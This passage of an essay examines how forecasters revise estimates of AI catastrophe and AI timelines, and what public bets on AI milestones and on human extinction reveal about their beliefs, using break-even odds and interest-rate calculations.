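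Carlsmith applies this to a figure from the philosopher David Thorstad, 0.00002%, or one in five million. Thorstad himself doubted that estimating AI risk was methodologically sound. A person who starts at that figure, sees an impressive new model and moves to 1% has multiplied their credence by 50,000. Beforehand, they should have thought the chance of ever making such a move was at most one in 50,000. If they had thought a model this good was more likely than not, its arrival could at most double their credence, to one in 2.5 million.

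A coherent person can sometimes predict the direction in which their probability will next change, though people often assume otherwise. Carlsmith gives an example, which he takes from the researcher Katja Grace, of a passenger in a boat on a river. The passenger thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill them, so their credence in dying is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will say so. The passenger therefore has an 80% chance of seeing no sign and raising their credence to 10%, and a 20% chance of seeing the sign and lowering it to zero. People who think advanced AI is likely and a catastrophe unlikely may be in the same position. They can expect to grow somewhat more worried as the technology gets closer, but a jump to 50% would need evidence that surprised them.

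Carlsmith's best example is his own estimate. In a 2021 report, he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then at 65%, which together imply about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such AI arrives. When he imagined facing machines that surpassed people in science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be more frightened than an 8% risk would warrant, and he soon more than doubled his estimate. He allows that new evidence may have justified the change, but thinks he may simply have been wrong the first time, in which case he thinks it best to just admit the mistake.

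The two published figures exposed a tension in Carlsmith's views but couldn't show how to resolve it. He trusts his future self, who will have seen more. He admits that this isn't always wise, because someone with a phobia of flying shouldn't adopt today the crash estimate they will have on the plane.

He also warns against using the rule on numbers that nobody has thought about. Someone pressed for the probability that the next president will be a potato might say one in 10⁵⁰, and a second later one in 10⁴⁰. By the rule, this is an outrageous change, but the person never had a considered credence. Serious estimates can have a milder form of the same problem. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, which is also a public revision that gives its reasons, describes some of the views in it as "pretty reflectively unstable", meaning that further thought alone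 might change them.

### How much a credence should move

A second test needs only the series of numbers, without any statement of how the forecaster would react to news. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, measure movement by squaring each change in a credence and adding up the squares. Their measure of uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. They prove that a coherent forecaster's expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty. When a credence goes from p to r, the difference between the movement and the fall is

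(r − p)² − [p(1 − p) − r(1 − r)] = (2p − 1)(p − r)

The possible values of r must average out at p, so the right-hand side is zero on average.

A person about to see two tosses of a fair coin gives a 25% chance to two heads. If the first toss is tails, the probability drops to zero, a movement of 0.0625 when measured as the square of the change. If the first toss is heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 0.3125. The average of the two totals is 0.1875, which equals the initial uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75.

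If someone's p(doom) goes from 10% to 30%, back to 10%, up to 30% and back to 10% again, each change adds 0.04 to their movement, for a total of 0.16. They are no more certain at the end than at the start, and even a full answer to the question would have reduced their uncertainty by only 0.09. They have moved almost twice as much as a coherent forecaster who starts at 10% can expect to move in total.

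One such path is still weak evidence against them, because the theorem concerns averages. The coin watcher exceeds the expected movement half the time without making any mistake. Coherent forecasters who start at 10% could reach a movement of 0.16 up to 56% of the time, by Augenblick and Rabin's simplest bound. Rejecting coherence with 95% confidence from a single path requires a movement of more than 1.64 under their improved bound, or over 40 changes of 20 points each. Augenblick and Rabin consider these bounds very conservative.

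A commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggested a stricter calculation for repeated swings. The chance of going from 10% to 30% is at most one in three, and the chance of returning is at most seven in nine, so the chance of two round trips is at most 6.7%. A critic who searches fifteen honest forecasters' records could well find this pattern in one of them, even though it looks suspicious on its own.

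The test becomes useful with many forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, who had updated their probabilities for nearly 300 geopolitical events. On average, these probabilities moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified, and people who moved a lot on one event tended to do so on others. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) shows, using an experiment and data from betting and financial markets, that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Most AI news is weak evidence about extinction, so a p(doom) that jumps with every model release probably moves too much.

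Carlsmith reports that his worry varies from day to day. On some days he can't see how things could go well, and on others the argument for catastrophe seems oddly specific. Grace suggested to him that people can keep only part of the evidence in mind at once. If so, a forecaster might do better to publish an average of estimates made on several days.

Passing either test doesn't show that a forecaster is right. Augenblick and Rabin point out that someone who reasons correctly from irrelevant evidence, or who misses important evidence, will still pass. A person who says 10% every year, whatever happens, will also pass, at least until the question resolves. Two coherent forecasters can also keep disagreeing widely, as many did in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

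### Revisions with reasons

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, publishes its revisions in unusual detail. Its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) tracks changes in the year by which Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland saw a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

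| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The AI Futures Project then moved its dates earlier. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, gives forecasts for "automated coders", a milestone reached when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

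Kokotajlo and Lifland gave reasons that a reader can check or dispute. METR, a research organisation, measures how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that AI models can complete. Both forecasters had thought this length was doubling every 5.5 months, but they shortened their estimates because of new models and a revised version of METR's measurements, Kokotajlo to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the task length that he thought an automated coder would need to handle, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The faster doubling time is based largely on measurements, but the change from three years to one is a personal judgement and so is easier to doubt.

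In August 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its dates slightly earlier again. It had added two methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue, and all three gave similar dates. Kokotajlo took the agreement as a reason to be somewhat more confident. But the authors had chosen the inputs themselves and acknowledged that they might have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views.

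Forecasters on Metaculus moved the other way over a similar period, though on a different milestone. Their median date for "weakly general AI", which the site defines by a short list of tests, went from April 2027 in August 2025 to August 2028 in July 2026. No single reason explains a change like this, because the median combines many people's forecasts and the people forecasting keep changing.

A forecaster's median date can move later without the forecaster changing their mind. Suppose a forecaster thinks that a milestone, if it hasn't arrived yet, has a 10% chance of arriving in the next year. The median is then always about six and a half years away, so it moves a year later with each year that passes without the milestone. Over the eleven months between the two Metaculus dates, this forecaster's median would have moved eleven months later, while the crowd's moved sixteen.

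The coherence tests don't work on median dates. Augenblick and Rabin show that readers can't call even wild swings in a forecast average incoherent unless they know how widely the forecaster spreads the possibilities. Probabilities for a fixed deadline are much easier to check. In 2018, Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040, and had raised it to 40% by early 2020.

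A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data should reduce its uncertainty about automated coders. The project replied that on average it should, "or else we're messing something up", but that uncertainty could easily grow if progress looked slow, because the forecast would then spread over more years.

### Revision and blame

Frequent revision could help a forecaster escape blame. Someone might give an event a 5% chance for 99 weeks, switch to 60% a week before it happens, and then claim to have seen it coming. Readers can check that claim against the earlier numbers in a dated log. The forecaster's Brier score, averaged over the hundred weeks, is about 0.90, almost the same as it would have been without the late switch.

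A public log of revised forecasts works best if the forecaster writes it at the time. Kokotajlo and Lifland reconstructed part of theirs, and some of Kokotajlo's entries are for a "point of no return" or the automation of remote jobs rather than AGI. Of one revision in mid-2024, Lifland writes "I forget why I updated", and thinks it was partly because he had spent time around people who expected AGI sooner. The gap between the two men's medians shrank from 31 years in 2021 to four in January 2026, and without that remark readers could more easily mistake the change for two independent judges reaching the same conclusion.

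People who honestly revise a forecast can also be blamed unfairly. When the group published later dates at the end of 2025, the *Guardian* ran a headline saying that a leading expert had delayed his timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity". The article, like several others, compared 2027, the year the authors had once thought most likely, with newer figures of a different kind, such as medians. Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 when *AI 2027* came out. The authors could correct the press because they had records, though they admitted that they hadn't displayed their old medians prominently. Carlsmith thinks people resist changing their minds more out of embarrassment and concern for status than out of respect for consistency, and he asks others not to mock those who change theirs.

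A log is also less useful if the forecaster changes the question. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project was unclear about whether its dates allowed for government intervention, and some of its authors assumed there would be none. It then decided to forecast only what will happen if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. This makes the new dates harder to compare with the old ones, and if a government slows AI development, nobody will be able to mark the new forecasts wrong, however late automated coders arrive.

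## Bets on AI that can be settled

If a forecaster changes a question in their own prediction log, readers may not notice, but someone who has bet against the forecaster will, because the change could cost them money. A bet also gives outsiders a rough idea of what both parties believe, since people who care about winning don't usually accept odds at which they expect to lose money.

### What the odds reveal

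Suppose a person gives an event probability p and stakes a dollars on it to win b dollars. Their expected gain is

p × b − (1 − p) × a

The bet's expected value is positive only if the bettor's credence p is greater than a/(a + b), the break-even probability, at which it is zero.

In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill, the AI researcher Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen bet $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per capita grows by at least 15% within a year by the end of 2033. The break-even probability is 60,000/300,000, or 20%. If all five care only about their expected winnings, MacAskill's side must think the chance of such growth is above 20%, and Moll and Ho must think it is below 20%.

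The odds only set a limit on each side's credence. MacAskill would expect to gain from this bet whether his credence was 21% or 99%. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* gives both the odds and the credences of Remmelt and Marcus, two members of the Effective Altruism Forum. Remmelt stakes $5,000 against Marcus's $25,000 on a crash by the end of 2026, so the break-even probability is 16.7%. Remmelt puts the chance at about 25% and Marcus puts it at about 4%, so Remmelt expects to gain $2,500 and Marcus expects to gain $3,800. The odds alone would have shown only that Marcus's credence was below 16.7%.

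Marcus will almost certainly win. The bet's definition of a crash requires two of three conditions: OpenAI's annual revenue below $1.6 billion, Anthropic's below $400 million, or Nvidia's quarterly data-center revenue below $8.5 billion. By the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had combined annualized revenue of $30.4 billion.

### The Olympiad bet

The best-known settled bet on AI was between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two prominent AI safety researchers who both worry about AI's dangers. They disagreed about whether AI would advance smoothly or in sudden leaps, and looked for a near-term event on which their predictions differed. The best they found was whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by 2025. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, recorded a probability of 8% for himself and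 at least 16% for Yudkowsky, which he later treated as exactly 16%. He mentioned no money, only "epistemic credit" for the winner.

In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six Olympiad problems, scoring 35 points out of 42, the minimum for gold. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), the Olympiad's president confirmed Google's score, while three former medallists graded OpenAI's solutions. A reader later reported under Christiano's post that he had confirmed the result for a prediction market on the bet.

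Yudkowsky gave the event twice the probability that Christiano did, so the result favours him by a likelihood ratio of two, or one "bit". An observer who had trusted them equally should now favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1. An observer who began with 10% confidence in Yudkowsky's judgement and 90% in Christiano's should raise the 10% to about 18%. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 92 to 84 in Christiano's favour, or about 1.1.

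It takes many bets like this one to show which of two forecasters is more accurate. If 16% was the right probability, most such questions would still resolve "no", and each "no" would slightly favour Christiano. On average, it would take about 87 independent questions to reach odds of 20 to 1 in Yudkowsky's favour.

Winning the bet should probably less than double the weight observers give to the winner's views. Christiano suggested that observers who had given the two men equal weight should give Yudkowsky twice as much if he won. A reader thought a factor of 1.05 was more reasonable, since neither man had spent much effort on the question. Christiano mostly agreed and moved his suggestion to a footnote, because the bet compared a few hours' thought by each of them rather than their full views of AI.

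Christiano said beforehand that an AI winning the medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and of an abrupt takeoff from 30% to 50%. But he expected to learn little about the deeper disagreement, because the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in.

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals were uninformative because of bad luck. The five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* gives more weight to the method, since both companies had used general language models. Christiano had thought gold was more likely to come from a traditional theorem prover in a year with a low threshold. Because the bet was on a yes-or-no question, Yudkowsky gets no extra credit for the method,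 which he hadn't predicted anyway.

The wording also caused trouble. Yudkowsky had spoken of the capability existing "by end of 2025", but Christiano meant an AI built before that July's contest. Traders in Manifold's market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* argued about whether a new model's success on the 2024 problems would count. Shortly before the 2025 contest, when the market stood at 45%, Christiano posted a long list of conditions there, covering time limits, partial credit and repeated attempts. He wrote that if Yudkowsky claimed victory from an attempt late in 2025, the two of them "just weren't predicting the same event", but the July result prevented that dispute.

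### Seven milestones

In April 2022 a forum post gave a chance of more than 30% that extremely dangerous AI was only three to seven years away. Matthew Barnett, who studied trends in AI, and Tamay Besiroglu thought this strongly overstated. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, offered to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one of seven things would happen by a fixed date:

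- a score above 80% on every subject in MMLU
- a score above 90% on MATH without a calculator
- a score above 80% on competition-level programming problems
- Olympiad gold
- a training run using a billion dollars' worth of computing, or more than 10³⁰ operations
- a robot that could load and empty a dishwasher at nearly human speed
- a self-driving Tesla that made less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles

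They offered even odds for the start of 2026, but for the start of 2030 they wanted $3 for every $1 they staked. One person accepted each version.

The offer contradicted the forum post less directly than Barnett and Besiroglu intended. Anyone betting against them on the 2030 version needed to be more than 75% sure that at least two milestones would be reached, while the post had claimed only about a 30% chance of something more drastic. Barnett and Besiroglu answered that their milestones fell well short of human-level AI, so anyone who believed the post should have thought them much more likely than 30%. When Barnett entered the 2030 bet, he said he would probably lose, which was consistent with making the bet because his side needed only a 25% chance of winning.

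Barnett conceded in March 2023, nearly three years before the first deadline, and Besiroglu conceded that December. In a comment on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, Barnett explained that his "AI timelines were simply too long" and that he had chosen the milestones carelessly. Past trends alone implied that he would lose unless progress slowed a lot. He had relied on others who described MATH as difficult, and when he finally looked at the problems himself, he found many of them simple. His concession is therefore stronger evidence that he misjudged the tests than that human-level AI was near, although he also came to expect human-level AI sooner.

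### Caplan's exams

By January 2023 Barnett was betting on rapid progress. ChatGPT had just earned a D on Bryan Caplan's labor economics midterm, and Caplan (2023) reasoned in *AI Bet!* that at least 95% of new technologies disappoint after grand promises. Barnett bet him $500, paid in advance, that an AI would get an A on at least five of Caplan's six most recent midterms by 30 January 2029. Caplan grades the exams, but Barnett can appeal to Alex Tabarrok, who may replace an exam that was flawed or unfairly graded.

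Caplan had expected a C within the year and a B in three years. Three months later, he reported in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* (2023) that OpenAI's GPT-4 had scored 73 out of 100 on the same exam, which would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. He wrote that "base rates have clearly failed me" but did not concede, because he thought he still had a 10–15% chance of winning by luck. Since the old exam might have been in the model's training data, he then tested GPT-4 on an exam for a new course. He reported in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* that it got the highest mark.

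The bet formally remains open until 2029, but Caplan wrote later in 2023 that Barnett would probably win, and by 2025 traders on Manifold gave Caplan a 7% chance. A loss would end a perfect record, which Caplan once put at 20 wins out of 20. One of his readers had already pointed out that someone who relies on base rates and always bets against new technology will be right 95% of the time but will miss every technology that transforms the world.

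### Open bets and their judges

Caplan made a second bet with Barnett that July, on whether world output would rise 30% above its previous peak in a single year. He later bet Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, that AI would not drastically change the world economy in either direction. Gary Marcus, a scientist and prominent AI sceptic, has a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, on whether AI will be able to do eight of ten tasks. The tasks range from following the plot of an unfamiliar film to making Nobel-calibre discoveries.

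| Bet | Stake on rapid change | Stake against | Break-even for the first side | Deadline | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill's side and Moll's side | $60,000 | $240,000 | 20% | End of 2033 | Official US data, with a neutral arbiter for disputes |
| Barnett and Caplan | $500 | $2,000 | 20% | Start of 2043 | Nobody named |
| Karnofsky and Caplan | $1,000 | $5,000 | 16.7% | End of 2044 | Caplan |
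| Brundage and Marcus | $20,000 | $2,000 | 90.9% | End of 2027 | A panel both accept |

The stakes in the Barnett and Caplan bet are the future value of shares bought in 2023. Caplan (2023) explains in *Explosive Growth Bet* that $2,000 in cash would be trivial if Barnett turned out to be right. But using shares changes the break-even probability, because they would probably be worth far more if he were right. If they rose tenfold in that case and threefold otherwise, Barnett would be risking $1,500 to win $20,000, and his break-even probability would be 7%. However, money matters less to people who are already rich, as most shareholders would be after such growth.

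In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan publishes the terms of a bet on world output. Karnofsky wins if Caplan finds it "plausible" that, in any year up to 2044, output is at least four times, or at most half, what it was in 2024. Quadrupling over the full twenty years requires average growth of about 7% a year. They chose the "plausible" standard because official statistics might leave out strange forms of production, such as machines building things in space for their own purposes.

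Caplan therefore judges his own bet, and a stranger who doesn't trust him will learn less from a ruling in his favour than from one against him. The vague word "plausible" favours Karnofsky, and an unfair ruling would harm Caplan's reputation, which is worth more than $5,000. Still, he reads terms literally. He won a bet that Britain would not officially leave the European Union by 1 January 2020, although it left at the end of that month. In *Steyn on Our EU Bet*, he quotes his opponent agreeing that Caplan was "quite right".

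### What a stake proves

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) gives defenders of betting a strong example of exact wording. Moll posted a clause that measures growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession won't count. MacAskill posted one that counts only human beings in the population, because including AI systems would make output per head look smaller. Each man closed a loophole that could have made him lose the bet. They also named the data series and agreed that later revisions won't reopen a settled result.

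The writer Freddie deBoer offered Scott Alexander a wager that the economy would stay "normal" through February 2029. In a passage that Kling quotes in *AI and the Economy*, deBoer says he chose measures such as unemployment and wages because vague terms like AGI let people change the criteria later.

Bets also leave a record that is awkward to deny, and most of them cost the loser money. The bet between Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, is an exception. Each man has promised to donate his stake whoever wins, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity. Brundage's break-even probability of 90.9% is therefore weak evidence of his credence. Their post also warns readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. He needed only a 9.1% chance of winning to break even, but he might have accepted worse terms.

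Publicity can distort the odds in an ordinary bet too. A reader of Caplan (2016) asked why someone would bet with Caplan when an anonymous prediction market offered far better odds. He thought betting with Caplan had extra value, much as gamblers pay a casino partly for entertainment. Suppose someone bets on MacAskill's terms, staking $10,000 to win $40,000, and values the attention at $5,000 whether they win or lose. Their break-even probability falls from 20% to 10%.

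Concern for reputation can give a bettor a stronger reason to be right than the money alone, but it also prevents outsiders from reading the bettor's credence from the odds. If a person stakes $500 to win $2,000, and would also gain or lose reputation worth $10,000 to them, they are risking $10,500 to win $12,000. Their break-even probability is then 47%, although the published odds imply 20%.

When the stakes are large, the credence needed to accept a bet depends on the bettor's wealth. Someone who values every doubling of their wealth equally, and has $1 million, should stake $10,000 to win $40,000 at a credence just above 20%. With only $50,000, they would need about 27.5%. In *A bet for Samo Burja*, a former machine-learning engineer offers $1,000 against $100 that human-level AI will arrive within five years. The engineer apologizes for the small stake and explains that leaving a well-paid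 job for AI safety research was already a much larger bet. That choice is good evidence of sincerity, but it came with no agreed date or criteria for judging the forecast.

Despite these distortions, a bet can still be evidence of what someone believes. Someone who privately gave fast growth a 1% chance would expect to lose $9,500 on MacAskill's terms, and few people would pay that much for the attention. Ho has $200,000 at stake. But a $500 bet between well-paid people with large audiences is weak evidence of exactly what either believes.

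Refusing to bet is even weaker evidence. People may refuse because they can't afford the stake, suspect that the proposer knows more, or expect a future in which winnings are worthless. One reader complained that Barnett and Besiroglu were "signalling epistemic virtue by offering bets like this from a calm, unbothered position". Caplan holds that people should bet on any public statement or retract it. It is more reasonable to ask people who won't bet to publish a dated probability instead, which others can score.

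Others criticized Barnett and Besiroglu for giving no argument for their view. Barnett replied that people would make fewer bets if each one needed a written argument. That is probably true, but a bet without an argument gives nobody a reason to agree, which is the same defect Narayanan and Kapoor find in a bare probability. People can also easily treat the result as a contest of personalities. According to a reader's comment on a post by Caplan (2016), Tyler Cowen complained after losing a bet on unemployment that its ending was about the "relative status" of the people involved. The same reader thought Cowen was just annoyed at losing.

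### Whether bets change minds

No mainstream machine-learning researcher seems to have changed their view because of any of these bets. Hardly any of the losers were mainstream machine-learning researchers. Christiano already worked on AI safety, and Caplan is an economist. Christiano guessed in 2022 that most AI academics would have been on his side of the Olympiad bet, although another commenter thought most people working in deep learning would have given a probability above 16%. Academics who agreed with Christiano hadn't bet any money or published a probability of their own.

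Alexander Wei is the closest example of someone who changed his mind about AI risk because he lost a bet. In 2021, as a doctoral student of Jacob Steinhardt, he predicted that AI would solve 30% of the problems in the MATH benchmark by July 2025, and he thought everyone else's forecasts were too optimistic. He recalled this when he announced OpenAI's math Olympiad result, which came from a small team he led. But he made the prediction for a forecasting exercise, not a bet, and his years of working on the technology are more likely to have changed his mind. His remark was also about what AI can do, not how dangerous it is.

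Barnett is the best example of someone whose bet helped change his mind, since it gave him a reason to examine tests he had taken on trust. Caplan changed his mind within three months about whether AI could pass exams, but he still thinks explosive growth is very unlikely. These views are compatible because growth also depends on things that passing an economics exam doesn't speed up, such as getting building permits.

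*I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a bet against Michael Vassar, who asked his opponent how to turn such wins into "people actually updating". Christiano had already tried one method, writing down before the result how much it would change his other probabilities. Bettors could make this a standard term of their bets.

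## Bets on the end of the world

Nobody can collect the winnings from a bet on human extinction, so a person who expects extinction has no reason to accept one on ordinary terms, however long the odds. In January 2017 Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky got around this by having the sceptic pay first. Caplan, who found Yudkowsky's fear of AI "fanciful", sent him $100, which Yudkowsky could spend before the end if he was right. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI that doesn't share human values has ended the world by 1 January 2030.

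### The terms of the 2017 bet

Yudkowsky wrote the terms, and they favour Caplan on the definition of "ended". Caplan wins as long as biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth". He also wins if someone in control of an AI deliberately uses it to end the world, but not if someone builds one and turns it loose. If everybody still seems to be alive in 2030, Yudkowsky must pay, even if he suspects that humanity is in a simulation or is being deceived by an AI. If either man has died, his heirs take his place, though Yudkowsky's heir owes nothing unless the inheritance exceeds $200.

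The bet therefore covers much less than most people mean by p(doom). If an AI killed 99% of humanity and left the rest alive in the open, Caplan would win. He says he would have accepted the same odds on the end of the world from any cause, because he couldn't collect in any of those cases.

Yudkowsky also required Caplan's announcement to mention that Yudkowsky strongly preferred the world to survive and was trying to exploit Caplan's "amazing bet-winning abilities". In a comment explaining the joke, he said that in 2016 he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each, after betting that the Go program AlphaGo would not beat the champion Lee Sedol and that Donald Trump would not become president. Superforecasters had agreed with him both times. Caplan had won every bet he made, so Yudkowsky asked him to bet on the survival of the world.

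He warned readers that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong view of his. But he said they could infer something from the fact that, when he considered how to use Caplan's luck, survival until 2030 had seemed the most he could reasonably ask for. This suggests something about his intuitions in 2017 but doesn't give a probability.

### The break-even credence

Yudkowsky receives $100 and may have to repay $200. He has the money for thirteen years, which is worth something even if the world is certain to survive, so the odds are not simply the 50% that the two amounts suggest.

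Let S be the sum the sceptic pays now, R the sum the pessimist repays after T years, both in constant prices, and r the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation. A payment of R in T years is worth R/(1 + r)^T today. If p is the pessimist's credence that the world will end first, they expect to gain

S − (1 − p) × R/(1 + r)^T

Setting this to zero gives the break-even probability:

p = 1 − S(1 + r)^T/R

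For the 2017 bet, this is 50% if the real interest rate is zero, about 35% at 2%, and about 6% at 5%. At 5.5% it is roughly zero, because $100 would grow to $200 in thirteen years. Caplan did the same calculation and called the bet "primarily a bet that annualized real interest rates stay below 5.5%". He thought rates that high were very unlikely, but far more likely than Yudkowsky's doomsday.

A reader who wants to infer Yudkowsky's credence from the odds must first decide which interest rate applies to him. Raising the rate from 2% to 5% lowers the implied credence from about one in three to about one in seventeen, so nobody could have inferred a useful p(doom) from this bet even without his disclaimer.

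### Colbourn's shorter bets

Greg Colbourn, an investor who campaigns against AI development, has made two similar bets that end much sooner. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024) describes the larger one. Vasco Grilo had given most of his donations to a fund that mainly supports AI safety, but had come to think animal welfare was a better cause. He put the annual risk of human extinction over the next decade at one in ten million. Colbourn thought artificial general intelligence was at most five years away and about 90% likely to cause doom if it came.

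At Colbourn's request, Grilo sent €10,000 to PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027, Colbourn must pay €20,000, adjusted for inflation, to Grilo or an organisation Grilo chooses in January 2028.

Caplan (2026) describes the other bet in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*. He paid Colbourn $250 in the first half of 2026, on the terms Yudkowsky had accepted. Colbourn owes him $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by 1 January 2030.

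| Bet | Paid now | Owed if the world survives | Years | Break-even at 0% | At 2% | At 5% | Real interest rate at which break-even is zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Caplan, 2017 | $100 | $200 | 13 | 50% | 35% | 6% | 5.5% |
| Colbourn and Grilo, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 | 3.7 | 50% | 46% | 40% | 21% |
| Colbourn and Caplan, 2026 | $250 | $500 | 3.6 to 3.9 | 50% | 46% | 40% | about 20% |

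The shorter bets are stronger evidence of belief because ordinary interest explains less of the doubling. A person with no fear of AI might borrow at 5.5% a year above inflation for an ordinary reason, but would need a better reason to borrow at 20%. Caplan points out that the new terms are a better deal for him, since he doubles his money in under four years instead of almost thirteen. He adds that pessimists should also prefer the new terms, because AI has advanced much faster since 2017 than most people expected.

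Colbourn told readers of Grilo's post that he saw about a 50% chance of not having to repay because of doom, which roughly fits the odds he accepted. Grilo believed that Colbourn's median date for extinction was slightly after January 2028, which would mean Colbourn expected to lose a little, ignoring interest. Colbourn would have been more comfortable with five years but made an exception to get the bet arranged.

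### Is it just a loan?

The economist Scott Sumner, commenting on Caplan's 2017 announcement of the bet, asked whether he would still have to pay his mortgage if the world ended. He thought the bet was "really just a loan", apart from the publicity.

He was right, and this is a serious problem for the break-even formula, which compares the bet only with doing nothing. A pessimist who wants money now can also borrow it from a bank, and the end of the world would cancel that debt too. The pessimist's beliefs about AI therefore don't affect which debt is cheaper. Suppose Yudkowsky could have borrowed $100 for thirteen years at 5% above inflation. He would have owed $189 if the world survived, which is better than the bet. At 7%, he would have owed $241, and the bet would have been better.

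The bet can also make sense for Caplan however likely he thinks doom is, if he would otherwise have saved the $100. His savings and his winnings would both be worthless if humanity died out. If humanity survives, he is better off with the bet as long as Yudkowsky pays and $200 is more than his savings would have grown to.

Zach Stein-Perlman, the AI Impacts researcher who distorted his forecasts in Alexander's contest, raised this objection to Colbourn's bet with Grilo. He wrote that Colbourn, given his own beliefs, would have done better to borrow €10,000, give it to PauseAI, and pay back about €15,000 four years later. He argued that the market for such bets is the market for four-year personal loans.

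Colbourn replied that banks won't lend to him because he has no stable income. He could get loans secured on cryptocurrency at about 10% interest, but the rate could rise above 15% and he might lose his collateral. Even at 15% a year, though, a debt of €10,000 would grow to only about €16,700 by January 2028, compared with the €20,000 plus inflation he has promised Grilo. His difficulty borrowing therefore explains only part of his choice, unless he thought the risk to his collateral was large.

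Grilo answered the objection by saying that a pessimist who can find cheaper loans should take those first, until the next loan would cost as much as the bet, and then do both. That is sound advice for the pessimist, but it means that someone who turns down an extinction bet may just have a cheaper lender. An observer would have to look at all of that person's debts to learn about their beliefs.

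Stein-Perlman also objected that money matters to a person who expects to die only if they spend it before the end. If Colbourn receives €10,000 and sets aside €20,000 of his own to make sure he can repay, he has €10,000 less to spend than if he had never made the bet. Yudkowsky apparently agreed in a separate discussion with Colbourn.

Colbourn answered that he planned to keep about half of his money for the long term anyway, since he thought humanity had about a 50% chance of surviving the next five years. If so, setting some of it aside costs him little. But he also expected his investments, which include start-ups and cryptocurrency, to more than double if humanity survived. A person who is confident of doubling their money in under four years should accept Grilo's terms even if they think extinction is impossible, because the bet is a cheap way to stay invested.

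### Whether the pessimist will pay

A pessimist who expects to be dead by the repayment date has little reason to keep money for it. The sceptic can ask for security, but the pessimist then can't spend that money before the end. If the security fully protects the sceptic, the pessimist has nothing to gain from the bet.

One reader of Caplan's 2017 post thought the most important question was whether both men or their estates would remember the bet in 2030 and bother to settle it. Another suggested that whether Yudkowsky repaid might depend on how worried he became about AI. For a sceptic who is certain that the world will survive, such a bet is worthwhile only if the chance of repayment is at least S(1 + r)^T/R, where S is the sum paid up front, R the promised repayment, T the number of years until it is due and r the real interest rate. For Caplan's bet with Yudkowsky, that minimum is 65%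 at a real interest rate of 2% and 94% at 5%. Grilo compared his bet with global shares, which he expected to return 5% a year after inflation, and found it worth making if he could count on about 60% of the promised sum. He expected to receive about 90% of the potential benefits.

Grilo's confidence rested on what he knew of Colbourn. A commenter wondered whether someone in Colbourn's position might rationally spend everything on preventing doom and deal with the damage to his reputation only if the world survived. Colbourn firmly rejected this, saying that people who burn shared resources for short-term gain had caused the danger from AI, and that he valued his reputation more than the amounts at stake. Grilo liked that Colbourn's motive was altruistic. He also expected the risk to look much the same in 2027 as it did in 2024, so he didn't expect Colbourn to feel a sudden need to keep the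 money.

Reputation may not be enough to guarantee payment between strangers. Colbourn has offered to bet up to $250,000 and to sell a rental house if he loses. Several people were interested in taking the other side, but he found it hard to guarantee payment. He considered a contract with the house as security, but learned that courts probably wouldn't enforce it. Both sides would have to trust an escrow agent to hold the money until the deadline. An automatic contract on a cryptocurrency network would need collateral worth far more than the debt, in case its value fell sharply.

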